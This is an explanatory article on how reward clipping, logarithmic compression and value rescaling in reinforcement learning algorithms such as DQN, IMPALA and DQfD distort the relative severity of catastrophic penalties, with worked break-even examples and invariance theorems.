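# Reward clipping and return compression in reinforcement learning: what happens to the severity of a catastrophe

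## Rewards, returns and what it means to preserve severity

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that the agent receives after one action, and the designer of the task decides which events earn which numbers. Many well-known algorithms shrink large rewards before learning from them, because neural networks learn badly from numbers of very different sizes. The bluntest method, reward clipping, replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Gentler methods apply a compressive transform, an increasing function that shrinks large numbers more than small ones.

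This often does little harm in a video game. It matters more when a designer uses the size of a negative reward to express how bad an accident is, such as −1 for a scratched bumper and −1,000 for a collision with a pedestrian. Severity here means how much worse one bad outcome is than another on the designer's original scale. Whether the trained agent still behaves as though the collision were a thousand times worse depends on what the algorithm shrinks and at which point in the calculation.

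### Reward, return, value and target

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low, and it receives a reward of 1 for each can. When the charge is low, the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. If it searches, the battery may run flat, and someone then has to rescue it. The robot then receives a reward of −3 and starts again with a high charge.

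Suppose the robot finds two cans in one period of searching, two in the next, and then runs out of battery. Its rewards are 2, 2 and −3. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return over these three steps is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × (−3) = 1.37.

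The same behaviour can lead to different returns, depending on luck. The value of a state is the expected return from that state, averaged over everything that might happen next, and the value of an action is the expected return after taking it in a given state. An action's value can easily differ from its immediate reward. For example, going home to recharge gives no immediate reward, but it may have the highest value of the three actions because it makes later searching safe. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

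The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. Most algorithms use the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Say the robot's current estimates are 10 for a high charge and 8 for a low one. It searches on a low charge and the battery runs flat. The reward is −3 and the next state is a high charge, so the value of the low charge, estimated from this step alone, is −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. This number is the target, and the prediction error is the target minus the old estimate, 6 − 8 = −2. If the robot had found two cans and stayed on a low charge, the target would have been 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2 and the error +1.2.

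The algorithm then moves the estimate some fraction of the way towards the target. With a step size of 0.1, the flat battery takes the estimate from 8 to 7.8. Over many repetitions the estimate settles near the average of the targets, because the usual training objective is the squared error and the mean is the prediction that minimises it, as Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*. If the battery runs flat one time in ten, and the two estimates stay fixed, the average target is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 9.2 = 8.88. A rare accident enters the value of an action through this average, so anything that changes the numbers before the averaging can change how much the accident counts.

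### Why large targets disturb a neural network

If the reward for a flat battery is −1,000 instead of −3, the target becomes −1,000 + 9 = −991 and the prediction error becomes −999. With the same step size, one accident lowers the estimate by almost 100 instead of 0.2.

If the robot kept its estimates in a table with one entry per state, a large correction to one entry would be only a nuisance. But a neural network uses the same weights to make predictions for all states, so a large correction for one state also changes the predictions for the others. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) warn that a large update to a deep network may move the weights into a region where the error is high everywhere.

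They also work out how the size of an update depends on the size of the targets. In the last layer of the network it grows in proportion: targets twice as large give updates twice as large. That is as it should be, since the last layer needs larger weights to produce larger predictions. The lower layers fare worse. The error reaches them multiplied by the weights of the last layer, and both of these factors grow with the targets, so each doubling of the targets quadruples the update. Take two tasks that differ only in that all rewards in one are a thousand times larger. Once the last layer has adapted, its updates are a thousand times larger in the second task, and those of the lower layers a million times. (A single freak accident in an otherwise mild task is less extreme, because the last layer's weights are still small when it arrives. Its factor is nearer a thousand.)

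A smaller step size can compensate, but the designer has to know the right one beforehand. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues showed the problem in a toy task in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An agent starts in the middle of a row of nine states. A step to the left gives a reward of −1, a step to the right gives a reward that grows with the distance from the left end, and reaching the right end gives a further 9. They multiplied all rewards by a constant, kept the learning algorithm unchanged, and measured the average reward (on the original scale) of 20 copies of the agent after 5,000 steps. Performance fell rapidly when the constant was much smaller or much larger than 1. The best behaviour is the same at every scale, so the drop in performance came from the learning alone.

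In a task this small, retuning the step size for each scale would have fixed the problem, but Hessel and colleagues say this isn't enough for larger problems. It also helps little when rewards within a single task vary widely in size, because a step size small enough for a target of −1,000 makes learning from rewards of 1 or 2 very slow. Researchers who want one set of settings for dozens of games face both difficulties. In *Pong* every reward is −1 or +1, while eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can earn 1,600. Shrinking the rewards is an easier solution, and researchers choose it for reasons unrelated to how bad they think the accident is.

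### A setback, a catastrophe and a break-even probability

One example is enough to compare the methods. An agent chooses between two actions. The safe action always leads to a setback, with a reward of −1. The risky action has probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, with a reward of −1,000. Otherwise nothing happens, and the reward is 0.

The value of the safe action is −1, and the value of the risky action is *p* × (−1,000) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = −1,000*p*. The two are equal at the break-even probability, *p* = 0.001. The agent should accept the setback if the catastrophe is more likely than one in a thousand, and take the risk if it is less likely.

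The same calculation works for a distorted reward. If the algorithm turns the setback into −*a* and the catastrophe into −*b*, and leaves 0 alone, the break-even probability is *a*/*b*. For example, a simple compressive transform takes the square root of the size of the loss and restores the minus sign. The setback stays at −1 and the catastrophe becomes −31.6, so the break-even probability rises to 1/31.6, or about 0.032. Even if its estimate of *p* is exact, the agent now accepts a risk of catastrophe up to 32 times as high as the break-even probability under the designer's rewards.

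### Four tests

"Preserving severity" can mean several things, and a method may do one and fail at another. Four tests keep them apart.

1. Single outcomes: does the agent still rank a worse outcome below a better one?
2. Sums over time: does it still rank a worse total of outcomes below a better total?
3. Gambles: does it still rank a gamble with a worse expected return below one with a better expected return?
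4. The safe choice: in the task at hand, does enough of the penalty survive for the agent to choose the safe action?

Any strictly increasing transform passes test 1, including the square root, which keeps −1,000 below both −1 and −999. But suppose the agent must choose between one catastrophe and 40 setbacks in a row, without discounting. On the designer's scale, the totals are −1,000 and −40. Taking the square root of each reward changes the totals to −31.6 and −40, so the agent prefers the catastrophe. The agent makes this mistake for any number of setbacks from 32 to 999, so the square root fails test 2.

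In test 3, the risky action has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. Its true value is −10, ten times as bad as the certain setback's −1. Taking the square root of each outcome's magnitude changes the risky action's value to −0.32 and leaves the setback's at −1, so the agent chooses the risky action.

The table compares the square root with a few other simple operations, again without discounting. "Equivalent setbacks" is the number of consecutive setbacks that count as much as one catastrophe.

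| Operation | Setback | Catastrophe | Equivalent setbacks | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Multiply each reward by 0.01 | −0.01 | −10 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Square root of each reward | −1 | −31.6 | 31.6 | 0.032 |
| Raise every reward below −50 to −50 | −1 | −50 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Square root of the whole return | −1 | −31.6 | 1,000 | 0.032 |

The last row shows why sums and gambles need separate tests. Here the algorithm adds up the original rewards and then takes the square root of the total. An increasing function of the total cannot change the order of the totals, so 40 setbacks (−6.3 after the square root) remain better than one catastrophe (−31.6), and the method passes test 2. But the agent judges a gamble by averaging the compressed totals, so it fails on gambles exactly as badly as if it had compressed each reward.

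However, a method that passes a later one of the first three tests also passes the earlier ones. A single outcome is a sum with one term, and a guaranteed sum is a gamble with only one possible result, so a method that ranks all gambles correctly also ranks sums and single outcomes correctly.

Unlike the other three tests, test 4 has an answer that depends on the task. The cap at −50 fails test 1 because it makes a loss of 50 and a loss of 1,000 identical. But if the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1, the capped risky action is worth −5 and the safe action −1, so the agent still chooses the safe one. Multiplying everything by 0.01 passes the first three tests but can fail the fourth. At *p* = 0.002, the safe action is worth −0.01 and the risky action −0.02, and a network whose predictions are off by 0.05 will often pick the wrong one.

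### Only a straight line keeps every gamble in order

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 what it takes to pass test 3 in full. Their theorem assumes four conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change which of them the person prefers. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. Multiplying that utility by a positive constant and adding any constant, which is called a positive affine transform, preserves every preference between gambles, and no other change to the utility does.

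The running example shows why. On the designer's scale, a certain loss of *x*, for any *x* between 0 and 1,000, is exactly as bad as a catastrophe with probability *x*/1,000. A transform *f* that keeps all rankings must keep this tie as well:

*f*(−*x*) = (*x*/1,000) × *f*(−1,000) + (1 − *x*/1,000) × *f*(0).

The right-hand side is the straight line between *f*(0) and *f*(−1,000), so *f* must be that line. If *f* bends anywhere, the agent will rank some pair of gambles in the wrong order.

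Reinforcement learning has the form that the theorem describes, with the return as the utility. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, introduces the agent's goal of maximizing the expected sum of rewards under the heading of the maximum expected utility principle. Applying a nonlinear function to the return therefore gives the agent a different utility, and with it a different attitude to risk.

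The certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that an agent ranks equal to a gamble, shows how much a utility function changes the agent's view of a risk. Udovichenko and colleagues calculate it by applying the utility to each outcome, averaging the results, and then undoing the utility. For a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000, the undistorted certainty equivalent is −10. If the utility takes the square root of the loss, the average is −0.316, and undoing the square root gives a certainty equivalent of −0.1, which is a tenth of a setback.

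Bending the reward scale can also make an agent more cautious. Udovichenko and colleagues study a deliberately cautious agent with the exponential utility *u*(*x*) = (1 − e^(−α*x*))/α, which magnifies large losses. At α = 0.001, a setback of −1 counts as −1.0005 and a catastrophe of −1,000 counts as −1,718, so the break-even probability falls to about 0.0006. Compression does the opposite and shrinks large losses relative to small ones. A designer might want either effect, but an engineer who compresses rewards to stabilise a network has usually not thought about attitudes to risk.

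### Which changes to the reward leave the best policy alone

The theorem requires all gambles to keep their order. An agent in a particular environment faces only some of those gambles, so more changes to the reward should be harmless there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

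If we only need to preserve the optimal policies in a known environment, we can change the rewards a great deal. We can give each state any new value, then set the rewards so that every previously optimal action attains that value in expectation and every other action falls short of it, if only slightly. Skalse and colleagues proved that a change to the rewards preserves the set of optimal policies exactly when it has this form. In the running example with *p* = 0.5, replacing a catastrophe of −1,000 with one of −3 would leave the optimal policy unchanged, since an expected −1.5 is still worse than −1.

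But the permitted changes depend on the probabilities. At *p* = 0.01, the same −3 makes the gamble look thirty times better than the setback. An algorithm that applies one fixed function to every reward in every task does not adjust for these probabilities. Skalse and colleagues note that increasing transforms that keep zero at zero do not always preserve optimal policies.

They have a similar result for test 2, illustrated by an environment with a single state and two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1 + γ. Taking the small reward twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the large reward once. The only transform of the rewards that preserves all such comparisons is multiplication by a positive constant. With γ = 0.9, the square root turns a tie at 1.9 into 1.9 against 1.38. In a different environment, where only one event earns any reward, every increasing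 transform that keeps zero at zero preserves the order of all returns. Whether a compressive transform reverses choices therefore depends on the task.

Skalse and colleagues recover von Neumann and Morgenstern's result for gambles over whole courses of events and translate it into rewards. Apart from changes to rewards for events that can never happen, two kinds of change preserve all preferences between these gambles. One is multiplying the rewards by a positive constant. The other is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Along any course of events, these additions cancel except for −Φ(starting state). If Φ is the same for all starting states, every return shifts by the same constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse for courses of events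 from a given state: a constant shift of the return always comes from potential shaping.

The constant in "add a constant" is therefore added to the return. Adding the same number to every reward can change which behaviour is best. Designers often teach an agent to leave a maze quickly by giving it −1 for every step. Adding 1 to each reward makes every route earn 0, so the agent has no reason to leave. Adding 2 makes every step earn +1, so the agent does best to stay inside forever. Adding the same number to each reward is safe when the task never ends, because every course of events then gains the same discounted total.

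Learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies, not just which ones are best. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that two reward functions order all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if one can be obtained from the other by potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistributing reward among the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

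Redistribution can erase a catastrophe from the reward. Suppose the risky action has *p* = 0.001, so that its average reward is −1. If we replace both the −1,000 for the catastrophe and the 0 for the lucky escape with −1, the average is still −1 and the ranking of policies is unchanged, but the reward no longer distinguishes a catastrophe from an escape. If *p* then rises to 0.01, the action's average reward falls to −10 under the original reward but stays at −1 under the redistributed one. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result: wherever the probabilities differ between the training environment and a new one, redistribution can give the action any average reward in the new environment. An agent can therefore behave impeccably in training under a reward that contains no information about severity, so the first three tests matter even when the reward passes the fourth.

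### Where the shrinking happens

Between the event and the agent's changed behaviour, a −1,000 passes through several calculations, and an algorithm can shrink it at each of them.

The reward itself is the earliest place where severity can be lost. If the algorithm clips a reward of −1,000 to −1 on arrival, no later step can recover the difference, because the learner never receives the original value.

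An algorithm can also leave the reward unchanged and compress the target. It adds the full −1,000 to the discounted value of the next state, compresses the sum, and trains the network to predict the result. To get a value on the original scale, it applies the inverse function to the network's prediction. This recovers a guaranteed loss of 1,000 exactly. It may not recover the expected value of a risk of losing 1,000 because, as with the certainty equivalent, averaging before compression can give a different result from averaging after it.

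The prediction error determines how much one experience corrects the network, so clipping the error can slow learning about a catastrophe even when the target is full-sized. Suppose an algorithm limits each error to between −1 and 1 and keeps its estimates in a table with a step size of 0.1. An estimate that starts at 0 then moves by only 0.1 with each catastrophe and needs about 10,000 of them to come near −1,000. Error clipping is easy to confuse with reward clipping, especially because DQN, the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games, used both, as van Hasselt and colleagues note.

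The last place where the scale of a catastrophe can change is the policy update. Many algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and scale each adjustment by the advantage, the amount by which an action turned out better or worse than the value of the state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that large advantages make changes to the policy too aggressive, and small ones slow down learning. The usual remedy is to normalise the advantages in each batch of experience, typically by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch has 1,000 steps, one with an advantage of −1,000 and the others with 0. The standard deviation is about 31.6, so the catastrophe's advantage becomes about −31.6. All differences within the batch shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. A batch without a catastrophe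 has a much smaller standard deviation, so an ordinary mistake can change the policy far more there than the same mistake would in a batch with a catastrophe.

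## Clipping and compressing individual rewards

DQN, which learns to play Atari games, is the best-known algorithm that clips rewards. DeepMind researchers introduced it in 2013 and published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2015. A neural network estimates the value of each available action from the last four frames, and the reward is the change in the game's score after each action.

### One set of settings for every game

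Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a single program that could learn as many games as possible. They used the same network, learning algorithm and settings for all seven games they tried, which was difficult because the scale of the scores varies so much between games. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible Atari scores range from 10 in *Surround* to 89 million in *Video Pinball*. A step size that suits one of these games won't work in the other.

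During training, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left rewards of 0 unchanged. This limits the size of the error derivatives, which determine how far each weight in the network moves, and so makes it easier to use the same step size in several games. They noted that the agent then cannot tell rewards of different sizes apart, which could hurt its performance. For the final evaluation they used the real scores. The agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

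The 2015 version clips only rewards outside the range −1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, as van Hasselt and colleagues describe. This rule and the earlier one agree in Atari, because scores are whole numbers, but they can differ a lot in other tasks. A loss of 0.01 stays at −0.01 under the later rule, but the earlier rule turns it into −1, the same as any other loss.

Other researchers adopted the practice quickly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), which replays surprising experiences to a DQN-style agent more often than ordinary ones, clips both rewards and errors "for stability reasons". *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) lists reward clipping among the settings that had become standard for Atari since DQN. It was still typical in 2023, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*.

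### A catastrophe for the price of a setback

In the running example, the setback of −1 is just inside the range, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping changes the catastrophe from −1,000 to −1. It therefore fails the first test, because the agent can no longer rank the two outcomes. It also fails the second test, because two setbacks in a row total −2, so the agent prefers one catastrophe to two setbacks.

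Clipping raises the break-even probability from 0.001 to 1. The risky action is now worth −*p* and the safe action −1, so the agent takes the risk at any probability below 1. At *p* = 0.99, the risky action has an expected reward of −990 on the designer's scale but −0.99 on the clipped one. Better training doesn't help, because an agent with perfect estimates of the clipped values will always choose the risky action. A badly trained agent might sometimes pick the safe action by mistake.

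With clipped rewards, the agent still avoids catastrophes if the safe action has no drawback, because that action is worth 0 and the risky one is worth −*p*. The lost severity matters when the safe action does have a drawback, such as a slower route or an unfinished job.

The effect of clipping also depends on the units of the rewards. If the designer first divides every reward by 1,000, the setback becomes −0.001 and the catastrophe −1. Both are now within the range, so the 2015 rule changes neither, and the break-even probability returns to 0.001. This solves the problem, but the designer has to know the largest penalty in advance, and the network has to distinguish values that differ by a thousandth. Rescaling doesn't help under the 2013 rule, because both losses still become −1.

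### One throw in *Bowling*

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen et al., 2018) illustrates the change with a simplified version of the Atari game *Bowling*, in which an episode is one throw and the reward is the number of pins knocked down. Under the original rewards, the best policy knocks down the most pins on average. Clipping gives one pin and ten pins the same reward of 1, so any policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

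A guaranteed strike is still optimal here, but so are much worse throws. If throws are uncertain, clipping can make the best policy suboptimal. Suppose a hard throw knocks down all ten pins nine times out of ten and otherwise lands in the gutter, while a gentle throw always knocks down exactly one pin. The hard throw has an expected reward of 9 and the gentle throw 1. After clipping, the expected rewards are 0.9 and 1, so the agent learns the gentle throw.

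Scores from the full game fit this account. In the results Pohlen and colleagues compiled, an average human scores 161 in *Bowling* and random play scores 35.2. Rainbow, an agent that combines the main improvements to DQN and clips rewards in the usual way, scores 30.0. DQfD, an agent that trains on the logarithm of each reward instead of clipping it, scores 97.0. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, though, because DQfD also learns from recordings of a human player.

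Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises the frequency of rewards, not their sum. Hessel and colleagues state this for games without negative rewards. If a game also has losses, and every gain or loss has a size of at least 1, the clipped return is the number of gains minus the number of losses, with later events counting for less.

Suppose an agent driving a delivery van receives a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered and −1,000 for each collision. Compared with careful driving, reckless driving delivers two more parcels a day and causes one more collision. Under these rewards, it lowers the daily total by 998. If each reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, the collision counts as only −1, so reckless driving raises the daily total by 1 and the agent learns to drive recklessly.

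Clipping shrinks large gains as well as large losses. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) observe in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that a DQN agent playing the detective game *Private Eye* has no reason to prefer an action that earns 25,000 points to one that earns 10. Clipping can therefore also make an agent too cautious, because it will pass up a large prize that requires two small losses along the way.

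### How good a heuristic clipping is

Clipping changes nothing in *Pong*, where every reward is already −1 or +1. It would be equally harmless in a game where every reward was −100 or +100, because it would only divide every reward by 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues call clipping a good heuristic in Atari but say it does not generalise to other domains.

The main argument for clipping is that it stabilizes learning. Pohlen and colleagues explain the problem that the DQN researchers ran into. The network has limited capacity, each round of training stops before the network fits its targets exactly, and the training data are random. If the targets also vary too much, the resulting errors can make learning diverge. In the running example with *p* = 0.01, clipping reduces the standard deviation of the risky action's rewards from about 99.5 to about 0.1. But nearly all of that variation came from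 the gap between an escape and a catastrophe, so clipping stabilizes learning by removing the information that the designer put into the penalty.

An experiment by Hessel and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. They trained a single network on all 57 Atari games at once using IMPALA, a system in which many copies of an agent collect experience for a central learner. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues introduced it in *IMPALA* (2018). Hessel and colleagues trained the network with and without clipping, then repeated both runs with PopArt, a method that rescales the learning targets of each game separately. The results are medians over the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. They are based on the real game scores, even when the agent was trained on clipped rewards.

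| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without clipping or PopArt, the agent learned nothing on at least half of the games. With PopArt, removing the clipping made little difference. So the large benefit in the first row came from keeping the numbers in a manageable range, which PopArt can do without changing the relative size of the rewards. Training one network on 57 games is also the hardest case, because games with huge scores dominate training, a problem that an agent playing only one game doesn't have.

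The second row also supports clipping, because the agent trained on clipped rewards got slightly higher real scores than the agent trained on the real scores. In a typical Atari game, scoring often and scoring highly evidently go together. According to Hessel and colleagues, these two objectives have to be sufficiently well aligned for clipping to work.

A median score over 57 Atari games is weak reassurance about catastrophes, because it would barely change if clipping ruined a handful of the games. Failure in an Atari game also usually means losing a life, not a thousand points, so few games require the agent to weigh frequent small losses against a rare enormous one. A task with severe accidents deliberately gives them large penalties, so an agent can do well by the frequency of its rewards and badly by their sum.

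Hester and colleagues report that clipping explained why a human player beat DQN in many games, and they give *Private Eye* as an example. Their results suggest that clipping was only part of the reason in that game. The human player still did much better there than an agent that received the same logarithmic rewards as DQfD but had no demonstrations. Hester and colleagues count *Private Eye* among the hardest games to explore, so an agent may never find the 25,000 points.

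Returns can still differ widely in scale after clipping, because the size of a return also depends on how often rewards arrive. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 on every step has a return of 100, while one that earns 1 on every hundredth step has a return of at most 1.6. Hessel and colleagues stress that, as a result, some games still influence a shared network much more than others.

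### When the catastrophe ends the episode

So far we have assumed that the agent can continue normally after a catastrophe. Often it can't, because the robot is broken or the game is over. The agent then also loses all the rewards it could still have earned, and clipping doesn't remove this loss.

The loss enters through the target. In the algorithm of Mnih and colleagues, the target after the last step of an episode is the reward alone, so the future counts as 0. Let *F* be the discounted value of the future that the agent would have had. With clipped rewards, the comparison is now:

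- safe action: −1 + *F*
- risky action: *p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × *F*

The two are equal at *p* = 1/(1 + *F*). If the agent expects no future reward, *F* is 0 and the break-even probability is 1, as before. If it earns 1 on every future step with a discount factor of 0.99, *F* is 99. A catastrophe then leaves it 100 units worse off than escaping one would, and the break-even probability falls to 0.01.

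That is a large improvement, although the agent still accepts about eleven times the risk it should. On the designer's scale the catastrophe also eliminates future rewards, so the correct break-even probability is 1/1,099, or about 0.0009. A longer horizon helps further, because with a discount factor of 0.999 future rewards can be worth almost 1,000.

This protection depends on how much reward the agent expects to earn, not on how bad the accident is. An agent that earns 1 every hundredth step would lose between about 0.6 and 1.6 units of future reward, so its break-even probability is between about 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that earns 1 per step but can observe that its task will end in ten steps has an *F* of about 9.5, so it accepts a risk of almost 10%. After clipping, any two accidents that end the episode are equivalent to the agent, whether the designer gave them −1 or −1,000. The loss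 of future reward doesn't deter the agent from a collision after which the van can drive on.

Atari researchers often strengthen this effect, perhaps without meaning to. Many games give the player several lives, and Pohlen and colleagues note that most authors end a training episode as soon as the agent loses one. They remark that this makes the agent risk averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. For example, suppose an agent expects 50 more points now and would expect 40 after losing a life. Losing the life lowers its expected score by 10 points, but if the episode ends there, the agent learns to treat the loss as 50 points. It still maximises an expected return, so it is not risk averse in an economist's sense, but it overestimates how many points it loses by dying.

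Pohlen and colleagues ended an episode only when the game was over or after 50,000 steps. They did not end it when the agent lost a life, because the agent learned from recordings of a human player who had played on after losing one.

If the expected future return is negative, ending the episode becomes attractive instead, because the value after termination is 0. Say a robot receives −1 for every step, like the agent in the maze, and is 20 steps from the exit. Walking there gives it a return of about −18.2. Throwing itself down the stairs ends the episode at once, with a reward of −1,000 on the designer's scale but only −1 after clipping. Clipping therefore changes the robot's best option from walking to the exit to throwing itself down the stairs.

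In the formula, the break-even probability exceeds 1 when *F* is below 0, so the agent takes the risky action whatever the odds. When *F* is below −1, the agent prefers the catastrophe to escaping it, because escaping only prolongs its losses. Clipping is therefore most dangerous in tasks with mainly negative rewards, including many in which a designer would want to penalise accidents.

### IMPALA's smaller penalties

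Ordinary clipping at least treats gains and losses alike. Espeholt and colleagues used it when they trained IMPALA on single tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game worlds. For DMLab-30, a collection of 30 such tasks, they replaced each reward *r* with

0.3 × min(tanh *r*, 0) + 5 × max(tanh *r*, 0).

The function tanh is close to *r* when *r* is small and levels off at −1 and 1. Only one of the two terms is ever different from 0. A loss goes through the first term and can never count for more than 0.3, while a gain goes through the second and can count for up to 5. (The version that Hessel and colleagues print has a minus sign in front of the 0.3, which would turn losses into gains.)

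Espeholt and colleagues call this "optimistic asymmetric clipping". According to Hessel and colleagues, its purpose was to encourage exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. An agent whose first attempts mostly fail may learn to do nothing before it ever succeeds. Suppose an attempt succeeds one time in ten, with a reward of 1, and otherwise brings a reward of −1. Its expected value is −0.8, so an agent that maximises the original rewards stops trying. After the transform, a success counts as 3.81 and a failure as −0.23. The expected value is now about +0.17, so the agent keeps trying and may improve.

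If the failure is instead a catastrophe of −1,000, the attempt is worth about −900 on the designer's scale. After the transform it is worth +0.11, because the catastrophe counts as only −0.3. The agent also keeps trying in this case, and would even if 92% of its attempts ended in catastrophe. Once transformed, a gain of about 0.06 on the original scale can offset any single loss, however large.

Mathematically, the function passes the first test, because tanh always increases and so maps −1,000 to a lower value than −10. In practice it may fail, because the two results differ by only about one part in a billion. The single-precision numbers that neural networks commonly use cannot represent such a small difference this close to 1, so both losses become exactly −0.3.

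This is harmless in a simulated maze, where a bias towards trying things is useful. But if an engineer copied the formula into a task where the size of a penalty matters, the agent would depend on the end of the episode to learn that an accident is serious, as it does with ordinary clipping.

### A logarithm for each reward

The agents that Hester and colleagues trained use a gentler transform with no cap. A human player had recorded between three and twelve games of each Atari title for DQfD, and this player was obviously trying to earn 25,000 points and not 10. To bring the agent's rewards closer to the human's, Hester and colleagues replaced each reward *r* with

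sign(*r*) × log(1 + |*r*|),

where sign(*r*) restores the plus or minus. They wanted to keep the numbers at a reasonable size for the network while still conveying the relative scale of the rewards. The agent now has a reason to prefer 25,000 points, which count as 10.1, to 10 points, which count as 2.4.

Logarithmic compression preserves the relative scale of rewards only weakly. Multiplying any large reward by ten adds about 2.3 to its compressed value. A reward of 25,000 is 2,500 times as large as a reward of 10, but only about four times as large after compression, so five compressed rewards of 10 add up to more than one compressed reward of 25,000.

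The transform compresses losses in the same way. A setback of −1 becomes −0.69 and a catastrophe of −1,000 becomes −6.9, so the catastrophe counts as much as about ten setbacks instead of a thousand. Three losses of 10 total −30 on the designer's scale but −7.2 after the transform, which makes them worse than the catastrophe. The method therefore passes the first test but fails the second.

The transform also fails the third test. The break-even probability becomes 0.69/6.9, or 0.1, which is a hundred times the correct figure. If the catastrophe has a probability of 0.05, the risky action is worth −50, so the agent should accept the setback instead. After the transform, the risky action is worth −0.35 and the setback −0.69, so the agent takes the risk.

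The table compares the three transforms for a catastrophe that does not end the episode. The last column covers a different choice, between doing nothing and taking an action that earns 1 unless it causes a catastrophe. It gives the highest probability of catastrophe at which the agent still acts.

| Transform of each reward | Setback | Catastrophe | Break-even probability | Risk accepted for a gain of 1 |
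|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Logarithm (DQfD) | −0.69 | −6.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Clipping (DQN) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric clipping (IMPALA) | −0.23 | −0.3 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The logarithm is clearly the best of the three here. IMPALA's transform looks slightly better than ordinary clipping when the agent must choose between two kinds of loss, and much worse when it can gain something.

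Hester and colleagues' results cannot show how much the logarithm contributed to DQfD's performance, because they gave all the agents in their own experiments the same logarithmic rewards. DQfD scored 40,908 points in *Private Eye*, where the best earlier result was 15,807, and 50.8 in *Pitfall*, a game with many losses and very few gains, where the best earlier result was 0. One would expect clipping to do damage in both games, but an agent also benefits greatly from watching a human play them, which could explain some of the improvement.

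Dividing all rewards by 1,000 before taking the logarithm also reduces the distortion, because log(1 + *x*) is almost a straight line when *x* is small. The setback becomes −0.001 and the catastrophe −0.69, so the break-even probability drops to about 0.0014, close to the correct figure. As with clipping, the setback may then be too small to affect what the network learns.

Another weakness of every transform of single rewards, except multiplication by a constant, is that the total depends on how the environment splits a loss into rewards. If a chemical leak does 1,000 units of damage and the agent receives this as a single reward of −1,000, the logarithm turns it into −6.9. Without discounting, the transformed rewards add up to about −240 if the damage arrives as 100 rewards of −10, and to −693 if it arrives as 1,000 rewards of −1. Clipping gives totals of −1, −100 and −1,000 in these three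 cases.

Clipping or compressing each reward therefore removes almost all of the penalty for sudden harm but keeps much of the penalty for slow harm. A designer could preserve more of the penalty for an accident by spreading it over many steps, if the episode lasts long enough. Discounting limits how much this helps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards clipped at −1, even an endless series of penalties adds up to only −100. A designer could instead add up the original rewards and compress only the total, which is the same however the loss is divided among steps.

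## Invertible value rescaling in Ape-X DQfD and R2D2

Pohlen and colleagues built Ape-X DQfD, an agent that works this way. Its network learns to predict compressed totals, and the algorithm undoes the compression whenever it needs a value on the original scale. This method is called value rescaling, and it spread when DeepMind used it in 2019 in R2D2, another of its agents for Atari games.

### The original Ape-X clipped its rewards

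Ape-X DQfD added the rescaling to an earlier agent, Ape-X. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X as a way to learn from far more experience. In its Atari experiments, 360 copies of the agent played at once and sent their experience to a shared memory, and a single learner replayed the most surprising parts. In these experiments, Ape-X clipped rewards, as DQN did, and did not transform the targets.

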